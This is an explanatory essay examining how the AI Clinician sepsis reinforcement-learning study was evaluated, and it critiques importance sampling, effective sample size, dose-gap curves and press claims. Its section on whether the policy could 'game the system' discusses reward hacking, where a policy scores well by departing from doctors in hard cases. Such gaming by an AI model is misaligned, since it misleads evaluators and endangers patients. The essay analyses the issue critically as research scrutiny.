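The clinicians' value passes this check, since the first two rows come close to the 16.4% of eRI patients who died in hospital. The AI policy's value is much harder to believe. With stays of 14.4 steps, it implies that better dosing of two treatments would have cut some 13,000 deaths to about 1,300. Even the last row, which is far too generous, implies less than half the observed mortality. The team noted that every attempt to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed over the previous 10 to 15 years. The 2017 forerunner had estimated a reduction of at most 3.6 percentage points.

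A WIS value mainly reflects the outcomes of the most heavily weighted patients, so 84.5 means that nearly all of them survived. The AI policy may have been good for them, or they may have been people who would have lived anyway.

The quartiles suggest that the number of such patients was small. The lower quartile of the AI policy's estimates, 84.3, equals the return of a single survivor with 18 steps. In the test with delayed laboratory results, the quartiles were 85.1 and 86.0, which equal the returns of survivors with 17 and 16 steps. The median there was also 85.1, so at least a quarter of the resamples gave practically the same value. This could be a coincidence, but an average dominated by one survivor would regularly land on these values, while an average over thousands of patients with different stays and outcomes rarely would. In a study published the same year, Gottesman and colleagues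 measured this problem using the effective sample size, the number of patients who in effect determine the estimate.

### Re-estimating the clinicians' policy

The denominators of the WIS weights come from an estimate of the clinicians' policy, based on how often doctors chose each dose in each state. A different clustering puts the patient in a different state, with different probabilities. Because the weight is a product, small errors multiply. If the estimated probability is 20% too low at each of 18 steps, the weight is about 55 times too high.

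The team tested this by holding the AI policy fixed and re-estimating the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings. The lower bound for the AI policy exceeded the upper bound for the clinicians' policy in 66.4% of cases, and the intervals overlapped in the rest. Whether the AI policy looked reliably better therefore depended on an arbitrary choice about how to group patients. The overlap does not show that the AI policy was worse, because requiring two 95% bounds to stay apart is a strict test.

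The team anticipated this concern. They wrote that they had chosen the policy with the best WIS result, so their procedure would have discarded the models in which a different estimate of the clinicians' policy led to a low value. That describes the procedure correctly but does not answer the objection, because the doctors in the records behaved in one particular way, and an estimate of their behaviour is not more accurate because it favours the AI policy. The figure appears only in the methods section, while the abstract includes the word "reliably".

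### Checks against deaths

The team also sorted the doctors' treatment decisions in the MIMIC-III training set into 100 groups by estimated value and plotted the actual mortality in each. Mortality was lower in groups with higher values, which the team took as confirmation that the model was well calibrated. The Python version estimates the values from the same patients whose deaths it plots, so a good match is to be expected. The check also covers only what doctors did, and a model can predict the results of usual care well while misjudging treatments that doctors seldom chose.

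The other comparison was the dose-gap curve, which plots mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. For each eRI patient, the team subtracted the recommended dose from the actual dose at every step and averaged the result over the stay, separately for fluids and vasopressors. For both treatments, mortality was lowest when the average difference was near zero and rose as the doses given moved further above or below the recommendation.

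Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI policy's. Readers without a background in reinforcement learning probably found this easier to understand than a WIS value.

The curves are weaker evidence than they look because they don't adjust for how ill the patients were. A patient whose vasopressor dose averaged 1 µg/kg/min more than recommended must have received at least that much, nearly seven times the dose of the woman with pneumonia, and people on such doses are gravely ill. Gottesman and colleagues also showed that policies with no medical merit can produce curves of the same shape.

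Averaging over the stay also lets excess and shortfall cancel out. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that a patient given a litre too much fluid at one time and a litre too little at another counts as having been treated exactly as the policy recommended. They drew new curves using the total absolute difference, which avoids this cancelling, and conceded that these gave "a different picture".

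To see whether the recommendations made medical sense, the team trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict when doctors gave each drug and when the AI policy recommended it. They ranked the measurements by how much each helped the prediction, and found that the policy relied mainly on sensible clinical and biological ones. This finding is more relevant to whether doctors could understand the advice than to whether it would help patients, because a policy can use sensible measurements and still recommend the wrong dose.

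### The limits the team stated

The paper's discussion lists several limitations. The team had to exclude hospitals and patients with poor or missing data. They applied the sepsis criteria slightly differently in the two databases because the eRI was too large for them to set a separate time window for each patient. They included only eRI patients whose sepsis began within 36 hours of admission, and took the first 72 hours of data for each. The discussion also mentions the switch from 90-day to hospital mortality and the laboratory results that doctors had not yet seen.

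These points concern the quality of the data. They omit what became the two main criticisms: confounding by signs not recorded in the database, and the possibility that a few patients largely determined the estimate. The methods section does acknowledge that the recorded data only partly represent a patient's true condition.

The team wrote that the work would "clearly require prospective evaluation" in clinical trials, with real-time data, and in other healthcare settings. In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues called the paper a proof of concept and the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They also described off-policy evaluation as a very difficult problem and an active area of research. These statements are more cautious than the abstract's claim that the model's treatment decisions "could improve patient outcomes".

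### How others described the result

The same November issue of *Nature Medicine* included a commentary by the machine-learning researcher Suchi Saria, *Individualized sepsis treatment using reinforcement learning* (2018). Its summary describes the AI Clinician work as a search for individualized ways to correct hypotension (low blood pressure) in sepsis, but the AI Clinician's reward gave no credit for restoring blood pressure.

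Imperial College London's announcement, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, made stronger claims than the paper. Wighton wrote that the system "made more reliable treatment decisions than human doctors" and had matched or beaten the doctors' decision 98% of the time. The 98% figure does not appear in the journal article. If it compares the values the model assigned to its own treatments and the doctors', a high figure is almost guaranteed, because policy iteration picks the treatment with the highest value in each state.

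The announcement also exaggerated how much the system had learned from. It quoted Anthony Gordon, one of the paper's two senior authors, as saying that the AI Clinician had learned from 100,000 patients. Aldo Faisal, the other, said that an intensive-care doctor sees roughly 15,000 patients in a career, and credited the system with the lifetime experience of eight doctors. The team built each model from 13,666 admissions, fewer than Faisal's figure for one doctor. Most of the 100,000 were eRI patients, and the team used their records only to test the finished policy. *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, an article in the trade press, repeated the university's account that the system had worked out the best strategy by going through 96,000 patients' records.

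On the day of publication, IEEE Spectrum's *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* correctly reported about 17,000 cases for training and 79,000 for testing, and made clear that nobody had tried the system on real patients. But it said the recommended treatments "were more likely to keep patients alive" than the doctors' treatments, which presents an estimate from old records as an observed result. It also explained the learning as trying out actions at random, although the AI Clinician learned only from the doctors' past choices.

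The same article described the team's next step, in which the AI Clinician would receive live data from a hospital's electronic records and make recommendations that the doctors could not see. The researchers would then check whether patients fared better when their doctors had chosen the recommended treatment. Such a trial would be safe for patients and would show whether the software works with real-time data. But its comparison of outcomes would have the same weakness as the dose-gap curves, because the doctors would still decide who received which dose.

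## The 2018 study of how such policies are evaluated

Researchers had described the main weaknesses of this kind of evidence before the AI Clinician paper came out, and three of that paper's authors were among them. Gottesman and colleagues released their study as a preprint in May 2018, while *Nature Medicine* was reviewing the manuscript by Komorowski and colleagues, which it had received in March and accepted on 13 August. Komorowski, Faisal and Leo Anthony Celi were among the preprint's 19 authors, most of whom worked at Harvard or MIT. In the AI Clinician paper, Komorowski and colleagues thank Omer Gottesman and Finale Doshi-Velez, the preprint's first and last authors, for help with the methods.

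The preprint tested newly trained policies, not the AI Clinician itself. The set-up was similar: 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, 47 variables in four-hour steps, the same grid of 25 treatments, and a reward given only at the end of the record, based on survival at 90 days. The preprint describes no rule against rare treatments, whereas the AI Clinician had one. The results therefore show what can go wrong when researchers apply these methods to these records, but the AI Clinician could have done better or worse on each point.

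### Little treatment for the sickest patients

The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which makes little medical sense. Gottesman and colleagues traced this to a gap in the records. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died because they were so ill. The records included no comparable untreated patients, so the algorithm had no evidence that withholding treatment would be worse.

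Suppose that 60% of the patients in some severe state died on a high dose of vasopressor. Ignoring discounting, the value of that treatment is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. If giving nothing was never tried in that state, and the algorithm's estimate for an untried treatment starts at zero, there are no deaths to lower that estimate. The algorithm then ranks giving nothing above a drug on which 40% of patients survived.

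Raghu and colleagues had seen the same tendency in one of their 2017 policies and attributed it to the small number of severe cases. Riachi and colleagues attribute it to that policy's reward, which subtracted points for high SOFA scores and so made the treatment of very sick patients look bad even when it worked. Such a penalty may contribute, but it cannot be the whole cause, because the policies in the preprint had a reward only at the end.

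The AI Clinician's restriction on rare treatments guards against the crudest form of this error. It also recommended more vasopressor on average than the doctors gave, whereas this error would lead it to recommend less. But an average over all patients can hide doses that are too low for the few who are sickest.

In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues let the algorithm decide only when to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube). Its policy intubated noticeably more often than the doctors did. The algorithm had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could choose. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. The AI Clinician controls only two treatments, so it might conceivably recommend a vasopressor for a patient who needs a different treatment, such as surgery to remove the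 source of infection.

### Different clusters, different advice

K-means clustering starts from randomly placed centres, and different starts can produce different clusters. To measure this effect, Gottesman and colleagues grouped their patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the process four times with the same patients and algorithm but new random starts. On average, the four new policies agreed with the original one on 26% of treatment choices (plus or minus 5 points). When the researchers used 200 clusters instead, agreement with the original 100-cluster policy fell to 14% (plus or minus 2 points).

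Two policies that each picked one of 25 treatments at random would agree 4% of the time, so the runs agreed more often than they would by chance. Still, one run might recommend norepinephrine for the woman with pneumonia and another might recommend fluid alone, although nothing about her had changed.

The figures may overstate the problem. Probably only identical treatments counted as agreement, so two policies that recommended neighbouring fluid levels would have counted as disagreeing. The preprint doesn't report how far apart the doses were. The choice between two treatments also doesn't matter if they work equally well. But if the treatments have different effects, at least one of the two policies was wrong in about three out of four cases, and the clustering gives no way to tell which.

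The AI Clinician team built 500 clusterings and kept the one whose policy had the best lower bound. Riachi and colleagues describe this as following the preprint's guidance. But when a clustering is doubtful, Gottesman and colleagues advise asking experienced clinicians whether the states look reasonable as a basis for decisions or leave out something important, because no calculation can settle whether the states contain every confounder. Picking the best of 500 scores doesn't answer that question, and it relies on estimates whose reliability is in doubt.

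### Four estimators and four policies

Gottesman and colleagues next examined off-policy evaluation. They fixed a set of 750 clusters, the same number as in the AI Clinician, and randomly split the patients 50 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split, they learned a policy from the training patients and estimated its value on the 3,855 test patients.

The researchers compared four methods related to the weighted importance sampling (WIS) that the AI Clinician team used. The four were per-decision and doubly robust methods, each in an unweighted and a weighted version. Per-decision methods weight the reward at each step only by the treatments up to that step. Doubly robust methods start from a model's prediction and use the weighted patient data to correct its errors. Per-decision weighting helps little in sepsis because the only reward comes at the last step, where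 the weight is a product over the whole stay, as in WIS.

The unweighted versions failed because their estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted versions stayed within realistic limits, but the authors warn that the extreme variation in the unweighted estimates should also lower confidence in the weighted ones, which draw on the same few patients.

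They also estimated the value directly from a model built on the training patients. These estimates varied little but were far too optimistic. With the preprint's discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, a value of about 50 means that every patient survives. One model-based estimate was 70, which by the same formula would also require the average stay to shrink to about seven steps (the preprint gives fewer than six).

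The researchers then compared their learned policy with the doctors' own treatment, a policy of random doses and a policy of never giving either drug. Under the weighted doubly robust method, only the learned policy had fairly tight estimates above the doctors' value, but the medians of all four policies were close together and the spread was wide. This method also carries over some of the model's overestimation. When the researchers used the weighted per-decision method, which doesn't rely on a model, the learned policy no longer appeared to lead, and never giving either drug appeared best.

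A policy of never treating anyone can appear better than the care patients actually received, because its estimate can use only patients who went untreated. Suppose that 210 of 1,000 patients died, and that 100 of the 1,000 never received fluid or a vasopressor. These 100 were mostly the least ill, and only 5 of them died. The estimated mortality under the no-treatment policy would then be about 5%, compared with 21% among all the patients.

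Importance sampling corrects for this in principle, but only if the records contain very sick patients who went untreated. Doctors almost never make that choice, so such a patient would get an enormous weight and represent all the other very sick patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a later sepsis study, also notes that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients removes most of the deaths from the calculation and can score very well. This is one reason the 2021 study reports no off-policy values.

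### Effective sample size

To find out how many patients the estimates depended on, Gottesman and colleagues counted the test patients whose treatment had matched the learned policy at every step. For a policy with a single recommendation in each state, all other patients have a weight of zero. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients matched throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients.

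The authors call this number the effective sample size. With 25 patients, one death more or less changes the mortality rate by 4 percentage points, which is more than the entire improvement Raghu and colleagues estimated in 2017. If 5 of the 25 died, the usual 95% margin of error around the 20% mortality rate would be about 16 points either way.

The 25 patients are also unusual in having short stays, which alone can raise a policy's score. With a discount factor of 0.95, a survivor's return is about 83 after 3.7 steps and about 51 after 13. In a plain weighted average, a group with the cohort's usual mortality of 21% would therefore score about 48 after short stays, against 30 after stays of ordinary length. The AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99 makes this distortion much smaller, but the more basic problem remains that patients with short stays differ medically from the rest.

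To check whether the learned policy was simply too far from ordinary practice, the researchers evaluated a policy that always takes the doctors' most common choice, which is as close to the doctors as a policy with one recommendation per state can get. Only 167 of the 3,855 patients received treatment that matched it throughout, and their average stay was 6 steps.

Counting the non-zero weights no longer works for a softened policy such as the AI Clinician's, because no patient then has a weight of exactly zero. The usual measure takes the size of the weights into account:

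ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of patient i. If 100 patients have equal weights, the formula gives 100. If one patient has nearly all the weight, it gives a number close to 1. For Patients A and B in the earlier example, with weights of 35.9 and 0.0091, the effective sample size is 1.0005. Softening the policy kept B in the calculation, but the estimate still rests on A alone.

Effective sample size shrinks with the length of stay because every further step is another chance for the doctor and the policy to disagree. If they agree 60% of the time at each step, 36% of patients match after two steps and about 0.13% after 13. More generally, if m is the average of the squared ratio π_AI/π_C at one step, and the steps are independent and alike, the effective sample size for N patients with T steps is roughly

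ESS ≈ N / mᵀ

A larger m means a faster decline. For a policy with one recommendation per state, m is 1 divided by the rate of agreement. Softening the policy lowers m by an amount that depends on the method. The AI Clinician team shared 1% of the probability equally among the 24 other treatments. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, instead let the policy follow the doctors' habits 10% of the time. The table applies the formula to 3,855 patients, assuming 60% agreement at every step. The calculation for the AI Clinician's softening also assumes that doctors chose the other 24 treatments equally often.

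| Steps per patient | One recommendation per state | Softened as in the AI Clinician | Softened as in Sun and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,313 | 2,360 | 2,503 |
| 4 | 500 | 541 | 685 |
| 8 | 65 | 76 | 122 |
| 13 | 5 | 7 | 14 |

The AI Clinician's softening hardly helps, because under these assumptions a single disagreement still makes a patient's weight 66 times smaller than agreement would. The milder penalty in the last column doubles the number at 13 steps, but the estimate then describes a mixture of the new policy and ordinary care. The preprint's figure of 25 is higher than the 5 in the table's bottom row partly because real stays vary in length and most of the matches come from short ones.

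Finer time steps make the problem worse. A 72-hour record has 18 four-hour steps but 72 one-hour steps. Sun and Tang note that the extra steps directly increase the variance of the estimate, and they capped the weights to compare step sizes fairly.

Komorowski and colleagues did not report an effective sample size for the AI Clinician. The preprint's share, 25 out of 3,855, would correspond to about 500 of the 79,073 eRI patients. That number would be usable if the 500 had similar weights, but the weights depend on a product of up to 18 ratios, so a handful of these patients could dominate the estimate. Without the weights, nobody can tell how many patients support the value of 84.5.

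Some later sepsis studies do report the effective sample size. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022), which uses MIMIC-III data, gives it next to each estimated value as a measure of how far the test patients and the policy overlap. Larger databases have not solved the problem. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for clot-preventing drugs using data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients and found an effective sample size of 0.21%, or about 94 patients. Doctors chose among the six treatments very unevenly, with 59% of patients on one of them and under 2% on another, so few patients' records match a policy that departs from the usual choices. Long stays were not the cause, since each patient had only two decision points. Rhee judged importance sampling unusable and instead used a method that fits a separate model of the policy's value.

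### How the dose-gap curve gets its shape

Because importance sampling is hard to follow and often unreliable, researchers had also used the dose-gap curve, which Gottesman and colleagues call the U-curve method. In May 2017, Raghu and colleagues took the low mortality at a gap of zero as "indicating the validity of the learned policy". For one model's fluid doses, mortality instead fell as the gap grew, and they concluded that this model had learned a weaker policy for fluids. By November, Raghu and colleagues had softened "validity" to "potential validity".

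Gottesman and colleagues drew the curves for their own learned policy and got the familiar U-shape for both drugs, with the lowest mortality where the doctors had given the recommended dose. They then drew the same curves for two plainly bad policies, random doses and no treatment, and got U-shapes again. For vasopressors, the results for the three policies were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy is the clearest example. It always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap is the dose the patient received, and the curve plots mortality against dose. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap even if the drug has no effect on mortality.

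The other policies give similar curves because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so splitting them into quartiles gives several levels close to zero and one very wide top level. In the AI Clinician's version, the medians of the non-zero vasopressor levels are 0.04, 0.13, 0.27 and 0.68 µg/kg/min, and the published curve has an axis from −1 to +1. Unless a policy recommends the top level, its advice is almost the same as "none" on that scale.

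The next table gives an invented example in which mortality depends only on how ill the patients were. All doses are in µg/kg/min.

| Dose received | Mortality | Gap if the policy recommends 0 | Gap if it recommends 0.04 | Gap if it recommends 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| 0.13 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 45% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | 70% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

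For every policy, mortality is lowest near a gap of zero and rises to 70% at the right-hand end of the curve. The recommendation shifts the curve sideways by at most 0.13, which a reader would barely notice.

This accounts for the arm of the U where patients got more than the policy recommended. A no-treatment policy produces only that arm, since no dose can be below zero. Gottesman and colleagues say little about the other arm, where patients got less than recommended, except that patients with the highest recommended dose don't fit the pattern. Severity can explain that arm too. With the AI Clinician's dose levels, a patient can get more than 0.27 below the recommended dose only if the policy recommended the top level. A policy that has learned to recognize severe illness will recommend that level mostly for very sick patients, many of whom would die at any dose.

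The authors considered using dose levels of equal width instead of quartiles. Nearly all doses would then fall into the lowest levels, which would leave very few observations for the sickest patients. They generally advise against such ad hoc measures and recommend asking clinicians whether a policy makes sense.

The AI Clinician paper, published five months later with three of the same authors, still used the dose-gap curve. It shows curves for the AI policy but none for a random or zero-drug policy for comparison. Others also kept using the method. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents lower mortality at smaller gaps as a sign that following the policy could improve survival.

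*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports a more careful version of this analysis. It adjusts the outcomes with a statistical model and includes a random policy for comparison. Larger departures from the learned policies were associated with higher mortality, while the random policy showed only weak or inconsistent associations. This comparison makes it unlikely that the result is the same artifact that Gottesman and colleagues found. Confounding remains possible, because a learned policy resembles normal practice more than random doses do, and doctors may depart from normal practice when a patient is doing unusually badly. The statistical model can adjust for this only to the extent that the records capture the patient's condition.

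### Recommendations and the 2019 guidelines

Despite these results, Gottesman and colleagues did not want researchers to give up on hospital records. They called the records a gold mine and argued that it would be unethical not to use data that could improve care. Much of their advice was about choosing questions that the records could answer. An algorithm cannot find a brilliant treatment in the records if no doctor ever tried it, but it may be able to identify which of the doctors' decisions worked best and help other doctors imitate them. They therefore recommended that researchers consider only treatments with enough data behind them and prefer policies close to current practice, because off-policy methods can evaluate those more accurately.

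The AI Clinician partly follows this advice. It excludes rare treatments, but it would have given vasopressors far more often than the doctors did, which is a substantial change to current practice.

The preprint also recommends policies that offer several treatments, each with a level of confidence, and leave the choice to the doctor. Many more patients would then count towards the estimate, and doctors might also prefer such a system. The AI Clinician's 99% softening meets this recommendation only technically, because the program still shows the doctor a single pair of doses.

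The authors told researchers evaluating a policy to always examine the distribution of the weights and check that the effective sample size is large enough for the claim. To address confounding, they recommended working with clinicians to check that the records contain the information that guides treatment, and warned that compressing those records into fewer variables or clusters can discard confounders. They also wanted experts to review each stage, including the states and the reward, and to examine which measurements lead the policy to differ from the doctors, because a policy that relies on clinically irrelevant measurements has probably learned an error in the data.

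In January 2019, seven of the authors, again including Komorowski, Faisal and Celi, turned this advice into a two-page comment for medical readers. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) sets out three questions to ask of any such study.

- Did the algorithm have access to all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions? Severely ill patients may get fluids earlier than others and still do worse, so a careless analysis would blame the early fluids.
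- How much of the data actually supports the estimate? The comment repeats the preprint's result in rounder terms, as "only a few dozen" out of 3,855 patients. It concludes that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, and less so for discovering new treatments.
- Will the policy behave as intended with future patients? A reward for good blood pressure alone might lead to harmful doses of vasopressor. A policy may also fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of treatment have changed.

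The comment appeared in *Nature Medicine* less than three months after the journal published the AI Clinician paper. It cites that paper as an example of reinforcement learning for sepsis but doesn't assess it against the three questions.

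## The 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues and the authors' reply

On 8 February 2019, Jeter and colleagues at Emory University and the Georgia Institute of Technology posted an 11-page critique of the AI Clinician. They had rebuilt the method from its published description. They wrote partly in the tone of a blog, saying for instance that the zero-drug result "does not pass the smell test". Komorowski and colleagues replied on 6 March with a 13-page working paper.

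Most broadly, the critics complained that the paper made unqualified claims, which the press had repeated and which could harm patients if hospitals acted on them. Komorowski and colleagues answered that they had published a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and were surprised that anyone would confuse it with a finished product. The 2018 paper did call for clinical trials, but their reply did not address the publicity, such as the 98% claim repeated in *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*.

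### The high value of giving no drugs

In most of the team's 500 models, the zero-drug policy had scored higher than the clinicians' policy. Jeter and colleagues asked how leaving sepsis untreated could be better on average, and suspected a fault in the model or the scoring. They pointed out that nearly two thirds of the patients in both databases had never received a vasopressor. The zero-drug policy could therefore score well because of patients who had needed little treatment.

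Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the result for the zero-drug policy was misleading and attributed it to weighted importance sampling (WIS). For this policy, WIS discards patients who received either drug, so the estimate covers only the healthiest. This explains the result well. Neither side thinks that withholding treatment would save lives.

Jeter and colleagues and the AI Clinician team disagreed about whether the AI policy's score has the same bias. The team said it obviously does not, because the AI policy gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. They argued that if the bias were strong, the policy would mostly recommend no drugs. They added that the doctors' treatment was closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI policy was, yet had the lowest score of the three.

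The comparison with the doctors' treatment proves little. Every patient in the records received the doctors' treatment, so the estimate of its value includes both sicker and healthier patients. The estimate for any other policy depends on the patients whose doctors happened to follow it. These patients can be healthier than average even if the policy treats sicker patients aggressively.

Suppose a database has 10,000 patients, each with 13 time steps, and treatment does not affect survival. The policy being tested gives no vasopressor to mildly ill patients and a high dose to severely ill patients.

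| | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Mortality under any treatment | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that the doctor agrees with the policy at one step | 70% | 30% |
| Expected number of patients with agreement at all 13 steps | 48 | 0.0008 |

The true mortality under this policy is 22.5%, but the estimate would be about 5%, because it would almost certainly be based on about 48 mildly ill patients. Yet the policy gives half of all patients a high dose of vasopressor. Softening the policy as the AI Clinician team did would include severely ill patients in the calculation again, but they would usually still have less than 5% of the total weight.

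The bias would disappear in a large enough database, because the data would eventually include a severely ill patient whose treatment fully matched the policy. That patient would get a weight of about 6 million, compared with about 100 for a mildly ill one. With realistic numbers of patients, the bias can still affect a policy that gives drugs.

Whether the AI Clinician's estimate was biased in this way depends on how often doctors agreed with it about the sickest patients. Agreement is easy for mild cases, since doctors gave no vasopressor in 83% of time steps, while a patient in shock might be on any of four dose levels. But the AI policy would have started low doses in many patients whose doctors gave none, which reduces agreement about milder cases too. The team wrote that there was "no indication" of a bias towards the least sick, but they did not report how ill the heavily weighted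 patients were. A table of weights by initial SOFA score would have largely answered the question.

Policies with no medical merit can get good scores. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compares several policies on 500 MIMIC-III patients. A random policy had a negative value under the doubly robust method but a positive value under a method that relies on a fitted model. The effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the doctors' estimated behaviour.

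### Could the policy "game the system"?

The most serious charge by Jeter and colleagues was that the AI Clinician could learn to "game the system" by acting differently from doctors in difficult cases. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts in full against the doctors. But if the AI policy recommends other doses for that patient, the death gets almost no weight in the policy's score.

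This account of the scoring is correct. Komorowski and colleagues replied that little can be inferred when the two policies differ, whichever was right. That is true, but it does not solve the problem, because patients for whom no inference is possible are excluded from only one side of the comparison.

The charge that the policy *learned* to do this is mistaken. That would be reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. A program can learn to do that only if it receives the flawed score as feedback during training, and the AI Clinician did not. Policy iteration used the transition probabilities and the rewards for survival and death, without any importance weights. A death in the training data lowered the value of the treatment that preceded it, whatever the final policy recommended. Jeter and colleagues confused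 the evaluation with the learning when they wrote that decisions matching the doctors' and followed by good outcomes had the highest weight "in training".

The team made a similar mistake in defending the AI policy, reasoning that a bias towards untreated patients would have made the policy recommend no treatment. But the WIS score did not determine the policy's recommendation in any state, so the score could be badly biased even though the policy recommended plenty of vasopressor.

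The team used importance sampling at one later point, to select the model with the highest lower bound out of 500. This selection can favour the behaviour that Jeter and colleagues described, even if training did not encourage it. For example, two policies might differ only in one severe state, in which ten validation patients died on the usual dose. Those deaths lower the estimate for the policy that recommends the usual dose, but count for almost nothing in the estimate for the policy that recommends an unusual one. The second policy therefore scores better even if its dose is worse.

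*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* describes this flaw in general terms. A policy can change which treatment a patient gets but not which patients arrive in intensive care, so importance weights should preserve the share of each kind of patient. In a finite sample, nothing guarantees this. In the paper's example, half the patients get a reward of 1 from one treatment and 0 from every other. The other half get −1 from half of the treatments and −5 from the rest. The best possible average is 0, but a policy can score 1 by choosing an unrecorded treatment wherever the recorded ones went badly, even though some of these choices may lead to −5.

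The same paper cites the AI Clinician's separation of training and selection data as a safeguard that is generally not enough. A policy that scores well by avoiding what doctors usually do for the sickest patients will probably score well on new patients too, because their doctors usually treat the sickest patients the same way. The test on the eRI hospitals therefore could not rule the problem out either.

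Selection probably had a limited effect. The algorithms in that paper repeatedly adjust a policy to raise its weighted score, whereas the AI Clinician team only chose among 500 finished policies, each optimized for survival in its own model. The charge of reward hacking therefore doesn't apply to the training. A milder version is plausible for the selection, but nobody can confirm it without the weights.

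Confounding can also cause undertreatment, even without importance sampling, if the sickest patients in a state received the most vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues write that the system learns an association between treatment and poor outcomes because it doesn't account for causation. They attribute this to importance sampling, but a better evaluation method would not remove the association from the policy.

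### The re-run on 5,366 patients

Jeter and colleagues built their own version from MIMIC-III to see what such a policy would do at the bedside. They included 5,366 sepsis patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors and were much sicker than the original cohort, with a mortality of 40%. The researchers divided the records into one-hour steps, kept the 25 treatments, and again built 500 models.

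The doctors' treatment had a value of roughly 15 to 20, and the best AI policy had 40. By the critics' conversion, which ignores discounting, a value of 40 means a mortality of about 30%. The AI policy thus scored well above the doctors even in a cohort with no untreated patients, so the two thirds who never needed a vasopressor cannot fully explain such results. Jeter and colleagues did not report a zero-drug value for this cohort, which would have directly tested their explanation.

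They then plotted one patient's course. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) was below 65 mmHg for much of the time, but the re-created policy recommended neither fluid nor a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues concluded that, despite its high value, their AI Clinician had not learned to connect low pressure with the need for treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues rejected both the re-run and the example. They objected that the critics had used a different model and a small part of the data (a cohort 31% the size of the original), and that including only patients who received both drugs left out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. They also called the example patient "cherry-picked". The patient's doctors had tolerated a MAP of about 50 mmHg for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggested some unrecorded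 reason, so perhaps the patient should not have been in the training data.

These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about the original policy. One patient cannot show how often even the re-created policy makes such an error. But the example does show that a policy with a high estimated value can recommend no treatment during hours of low blood pressure, so relying on that value alone is risky. The team had the original policy and could have counted how often it recommended no treatment at a MAP below 65 mmHg, but their reply gives no such count.

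### Whether the model fits the patients

Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the transition probabilities, a table of about 14 million entries (750 × 750 × 25), fit the data. Komorowski and colleagues responded with their simulation of 2.5 million patients, run in 1,000 batches of 2,500. They reported the spread as well as the averages.

| | Simulation | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22.47% (standard deviation 0.86%) | 22.5% |
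| Length of stay in steps | 14.51 (standard deviation 0.23) | 14.42 (standard deviation 3.75) |

The simulation's averages closely match the records, but its spread in length of stay probably does not. Its standard deviation of 0.86% in mortality is about what chance would produce between batches of 2,500 patients, so its figures appear to describe variation between batches rather than between individual patients. The average of 2,500 patients varies one fiftieth as much as a single patient, so a standard deviation of 0.23 steps in length of stay between batches would imply about 11.5 steps between simulated patients, three times the 3.75 steps in the records.

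The likely reason is that the real records stop after 72 hours, or 18 steps. The model does not account for how long a patient has been in it, so some simulated patients leave early and others stay far beyond 18 steps. The simulation therefore matches the average length of stay but not its distribution. It is unclear how much this affected the recommended doses.

Even a perfect match would have tested the model only under the doctors' treatment. Riachi and colleagues describe an experiment with a sepsis simulator, where researchers could run a learned policy and observe its true value. Even when the algorithm could see the patients' full state, estimates from the fitted model were too high, and WIS came closer to the true value.

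As evidence of safety, the team reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They described this as "over 2/3 of the time", but it is a share of states, and some states are much more common than others. If doctors chose a recommended treatment 5% of the time, the WIS calculation multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99/0.05, or about 20, each time the patient received it. Two such agreements multiply the weight by 392 and three by about 7,800. In the other 237 states the factor is at least as large, so the estimate for a policy that often recommends uncommon treatments will depend on very few patients.

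### Four-hour averages

Blood pressure in sepsis can collapse and recover within four hours, and vasopressors act almost at once. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a four-hour average can hide the drop. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has a MAP of 74 mmHg that falls to 54 an hour later. Her doctor starts norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min, and the next two hourly readings are 66 and 78. The AI Clinician's data would show an average MAP of 68 and a vasopressor at level 3. If she survives, the model credits a vasopressor given at normal blood pressure.

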